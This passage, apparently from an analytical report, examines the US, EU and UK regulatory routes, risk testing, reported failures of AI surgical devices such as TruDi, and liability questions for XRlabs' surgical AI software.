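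It is unclear which route XRlabs would need, because each of the obvious categories fits badly:

- Stryker's new category is limited to orthopaedic surgery, according to the FDA's *Product Classification* entry for it.
- The category for AI that adds to live video covers endoscopes looking into "body cavities, hollow organs, and canals", according to another FDA *Product Classification* entry. An exoscope stays outside the body.
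- An existing category for augmented-reality guidance in orthopaedics excludes headsets that show the room through cameras, as the Vision Pro does, according to the FDA.
- Medivis has 510(k) clearance for augmented-reality guidance in brain surgery, according to AuntMinnie's *Medivis gets FDA clearance for AR neurosurgery platform*, but its product works mainly from scans.

A version that labels instruments on an ordinary monitor probably has the best chance of 510(k) clearance. A version for brain surgery through a Vision Pro may well need a De Novo request. XRlabs would do better to submit the two separately, so that questions about the headset don't delay the simpler product.

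On the earlier assumptions, XRlabs's money would last until the end of June 2028 with 25 employees. To get a decision by then, it would have to finish testing and submit either a De Novo request by mid-August 2027, if the review took as long as Stryker's, or a 510(k) by early January 2028, if the review took as long as Medtronic's.

### Changing a model after clearance

XRlabs will want to retrain its models as it collects more video. In the United States, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission. A company can make planned changes without another 510(k) if the FDA accepts its predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes, how the company will test each one, and what could go wrong.

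Moon Surgical (2025) announced that it had obtained such a plan for ScoPilot. In its clearance letter, the FDA confirmed that changes consistent with the plan need no new notification. Neither Medtronic's nor Stryker's product has such a plan. A plan for SurgicalOS might let XRlabs add training video from new hospitals, as long as the new model missed no more arteries than the old one on a fixed set of test videos. It probably could not cover a change from labelling arteries to recommending where to cut, because that would be a new intended use.

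### The European Union

In the EU, a device needs a CE mark, which is the manufacturer's declaration that it meets the rules. For most class I devices, the manufacturer can declare this on its own. For classes IIa, IIb and III, a notified body has to check the manufacturer's quality system and technical evidence. Notified bodies are independent organisations that governments authorise to assess devices.

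Under Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is at least class IIa if doctors use its output to make decisions about diagnosis or treatment. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A mistake about a brain artery can kill the patient, so on a literal reading of the rule, software that labels these arteries belongs in class III.

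The EU's guidance could allow a lower class because it distinguishes between software that informs a decision, software that drives it, and software that diagnoses or treats. For a critical condition, these correspond roughly to classes IIa, IIb and III. XRlabs might therefore describe its labels as additional information, but the notified body would judge that description against what the software does and how the company advertises it. XRlabs would find it difficult to argue that a label merely informs the surgeon, because its January release advertised software that "enhances decision-making".

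Software that controls another device is classified at least as high as that device, and when several rules apply, the strictest one determines the class. Older products may still have a lower class than they would get today. An apoQlar brochure that appears to date from about 2023 lists the company's mixed-reality planning product as class I in the EU and the UK, although it needed a 510(k) in the United States.

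The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, which includes any AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs checking by a notified body. This would cover SurgicalOS if it is in class IIa or above. The company would then have to manage the quality of its training data, keep logs, make human oversight possible, and show that the system is accurate and secure. A notified body can check most of this together with the ordinary device requirements. The Act also allows changes that the company planned and had assessed in advance, much as the American change plans do.

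The Act as adopted in 2024 applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028 at the latest. A delay might not help XRlabs much, since SurgicalOS could easily reach the European market after either date. In December 2025 the Commission proposed revising the Medical Device Regulation, including its rule on software, so the classes described above may also change.

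### The United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. Great Britain's rules still derive from older EU directives, which put much software in class I and let its manufacturers declare their own compliance. The MHRA plans to classify software more strictly. Great Britain has its own UKCA mark but also accepts CE-marked devices, so XRlabs could use one European approval in both the EU and Great Britain. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

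A company normally has to notify the MHRA at least 60 days before trying an unmarked device on UK patients, and get approval from a research ethics committee. Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have had stricter duties to monitor their devices after sale and report serious incidents. For SurgicalOS, this would mean collecting hospitals' reports of frozen pictures and wrong labels, including those that caused no injury.

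The MHRA started the AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox, in 2024 to work out how to regulate AI devices that fit the existing rules poorly. Companies, the regulator and health-service experts use a real product to examine a specific difficulty. Taking part does not give a company approval or exempt it from the usual requirements. It could still help XRlabs determine how much testing it must repeat each time it connects its software to a different exoscope. No regulator has much experience with that question, and the answer will largely determine the cost of supporting every manufacturer's equipment.

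### An example: software that highlights arteries

Suppose XRlabs wanted approval for software that outlines visible arteries on a separate monitor during open brain surgery, as additional information for the surgeon. The company would start with a risk analysis. The international standard, ISO 14971, requires the manufacturer to identify what could go wrong, estimate the harm, reduce the risk and check that the reduction worked.

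| Problem | Possible harm | Design response | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software misses an artery | The surgeon cuts it | Never mark an area as safe | Missed arteries, counted by patient and type |
| It outlines something else | The surgeon leaves tumour behind | Hide uncertain outlines | False outlines on video from new hospitals |
| The outline lags behind the tissue | The surgeon misjudges the position | Remove outlines after a fixed delay | Longest delay over several hours |
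| The outline covers a bleed | The surgeon reacts late | Thin lines and a pedal to hide them | Simulated bleeding |
| The computer crashes | The surgeon loses the picture | A direct cable from exoscope to main monitor | Pulling out cables during a simulated operation |

Some of these risks can be estimated by multiplying the chances of each step. Say the software misses an important artery at a dangerous moment in 5% of operations, the surgeon takes the missing outline as reassurance in 2% of those, and this leads to an injury one time in ten. Then the software causes an injury in

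0.05 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.0001

or one operation in 10,000. These are invented figures, and the second is the hardest to establish because it depends on how surgeons behave.

**Software testing.** The company has to test the model on patients whose video it did not use for training. Suppose it wants to show that the software finds the main artery in at least 90% of patients, and the true figure is 95%. For an 80% chance of success, with the usual 2.5% risk of passing software that only just reaches 90%, it needs about

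(1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.84 × √(0.95 × 0.05))² / (0.95 − 0.90)² ≈ 240 patients.

Thousands of frames from a few patients would not be a substitute, because frames from the same operation look alike. The London pituitary model was tested on 13 patients. XRlabs would also have to document and test the ordinary code around the model. Medtronic supplied what the FDA calls enhanced documentation, the level for software whose failure could lead to death or serious injury, even though its feature only provides information.

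**Functional safety** means designing a system to detect its own faults and respond safely. For example, a separate circuit might check for a signal from the main program every tenth of a second, and switch to the exoscope's direct picture if the signal stopped. XRlabs gives functional safety as a reason for its planned move to IGX Thor. However, no computer can guard against a model that outlines the wrong vessel with high confidence, because the hardware is still working correctly. XRlabs would also need approval for its complete system, whatever safety certificates NVIDIA's components have.

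US law requires makers of internet-capable medical devices to list their software components, monitor them for weaknesses and supply security updates. XRlabs' design has two cybersecurity weak points, the hospital network and the wireless link. ST 2110 video does not include encryption or proof of its source, so a faulty or hostile device on the same network might disrupt it or insert false frames. A separate network for the operating theatre would reduce this risk. XRlabs would also have to show that its wireless link keeps working near other equipment.

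**User studies.** Surgeons would use the software in a mock operating theatre, with some outlines deliberately missing or wrong. The FDA generally expects at least 15 people from each group of users, which is enough to find common problems but not rare ones. Even if none of the 15 were misled, the true rate at which surgeons are misled could be as high as 18%, by the method used earlier for complications. In the calculation above, replacing 2% with 18% raises the risk from one operation in 10,000 to about one in 1,100. A company would need many more simulated operations to rely on the 2% figure.

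**Clinical data.** Medtronic's clearance summary lists tests on surgical video, animal or human tissue outside the body, and simulated operations, but no trial on patients. The FDA might ask for more from software that outlines arteries, because mistakes could do more harm. The EU requires a clinical evaluation for every device, and companies usually have to run a clinical investigation for class III devices.

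XRlabs could begin by recording the software's outlines during real operations without showing them to the surgeon. This would measure accuracy at almost no risk to patients. If three hospitals each did four suitable operations a week, they would reach 240 patients in 20 weeks. XRlabs would then need a smaller study with the outlines visible, to see how surgeons used them.

### What has gone wrong with devices on the market

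The most worrying reports about a similar product concern TruDi, a navigation system that shows sinus surgeons where their instruments are inside the patient's head. Its maker, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added AI. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, a February 2026 Reuters investigation, found that the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years before the change, and of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events since.

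At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, according to those reports. Most cases allegedly involved TruDi giving surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. Brain fluid leaked from one patient's nose, a surgeon punctured the base of another patient's skull, and two patients reportedly had strokes after injuries to a major artery.

Both stroke patients, Erin Ralph and Donna Fernihough, are suing. Fernihough's suit alleges that Acclarent accepted a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology in order to release it quickly. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that there was "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between the AI and any injury. Reuters could not verify the patients' claims.

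The rise in reports is a good reason to investigate, but it can't prove that AI caused the injuries. Reports rose about ninefold, from about 2.7 a year (eight in three years) to roughly 24 a year (100 in a little over four years). Reuters doesn't give the number of operations, and if surgeons also used TruDi nine times as often, the number of reports per operation would not have changed. The FDA also warns that reports can lack detail and that it sometimes receives several about one incident. Publicity and lawsuits can prompt people to report problems they would previously have ignored.

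It is also unclear whether the AI was involved in the alleged errors. Reuters says the AI identifies anatomy and calculates a path between two points that the doctor chooses. If TruDi showed an instrument in the wrong place, the cause could instead be a fault in tracking or registration, which the system needed before it had AI. The same surgeon performed both operations that led to the lawsuits, so they are not fully independent evidence about the device. Investigators would need the system's logs, the scans and the surgical video to work out what happened. XRlabs should therefore record what its software displayed at each moment, as well as the original video.

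Reports on other AI devices have the same limits. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices, but only 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. At least 16 were claims that Medtronic's heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that the device had missed only one.

Recalls are somewhat better evidence, because a company or regulator has identified a fault. Researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls, according to Reuters, and 43% of them came within a year of authorisation. That was about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. A recall doesn't always require hospitals to stop using a product. In September 2025 Surgical Theater, one of XRlabs' competitors, warned customers that a software fault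 could misalign layers of medical images when someone rotated them by a large amount, according to the FDA. Customers could keep using the software until a patch was ready. XRlabs SIM also combines scans, so it needs tests for unusual cases like this.

The FDA may also have less capacity to find such faults before products go on sale. Current and former staff told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one of its key units had left after cuts in early 2025. The health department replied that the agency applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to others and is still recruiting. For XRlabs, fewer specialist reviewers could mean a less thorough or slower review.

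### Who is liable

Regulatory clearance doesn't settle who pays when a patient is injured. The US Supreme Court held in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that 510(k) clearance does not generally stop patients from suing the manufacturer. Companies may then dispute their roles, as Acclarent did in the TruDi cases when it told the courts that it had only distributed the system, not designed or manufactured it.

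XRlabs would struggle to use that defence because it has accepted responsibility for everything it added to the ORBEYE. Olympus could still face a claim if the exoscope itself failed, and so could a hospital if its staff had set up the network badly. A patient might have to sue all three to find out which was at fault.

The surgeon may be liable too. Medtronic's FDA summary states that users "remain fully responsible for clinical decisions". That is reasonable for a mark showing where an instrument left the screen, which the surgeon can check by moving the camera, but less so for an artery outline that the surgeon has no time to check. A court might not accept a warning in the manual as a complete defense.

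The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and explicitly includes software. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume a defect or a causal link when the claim is likely to be true, and the manufacturer then has to rebut that presumption. A claim for one serious brain injury could exceed XRlabs' whole seed round, so the company will need substantial insurance before it sells SurgicalOS in the EU.
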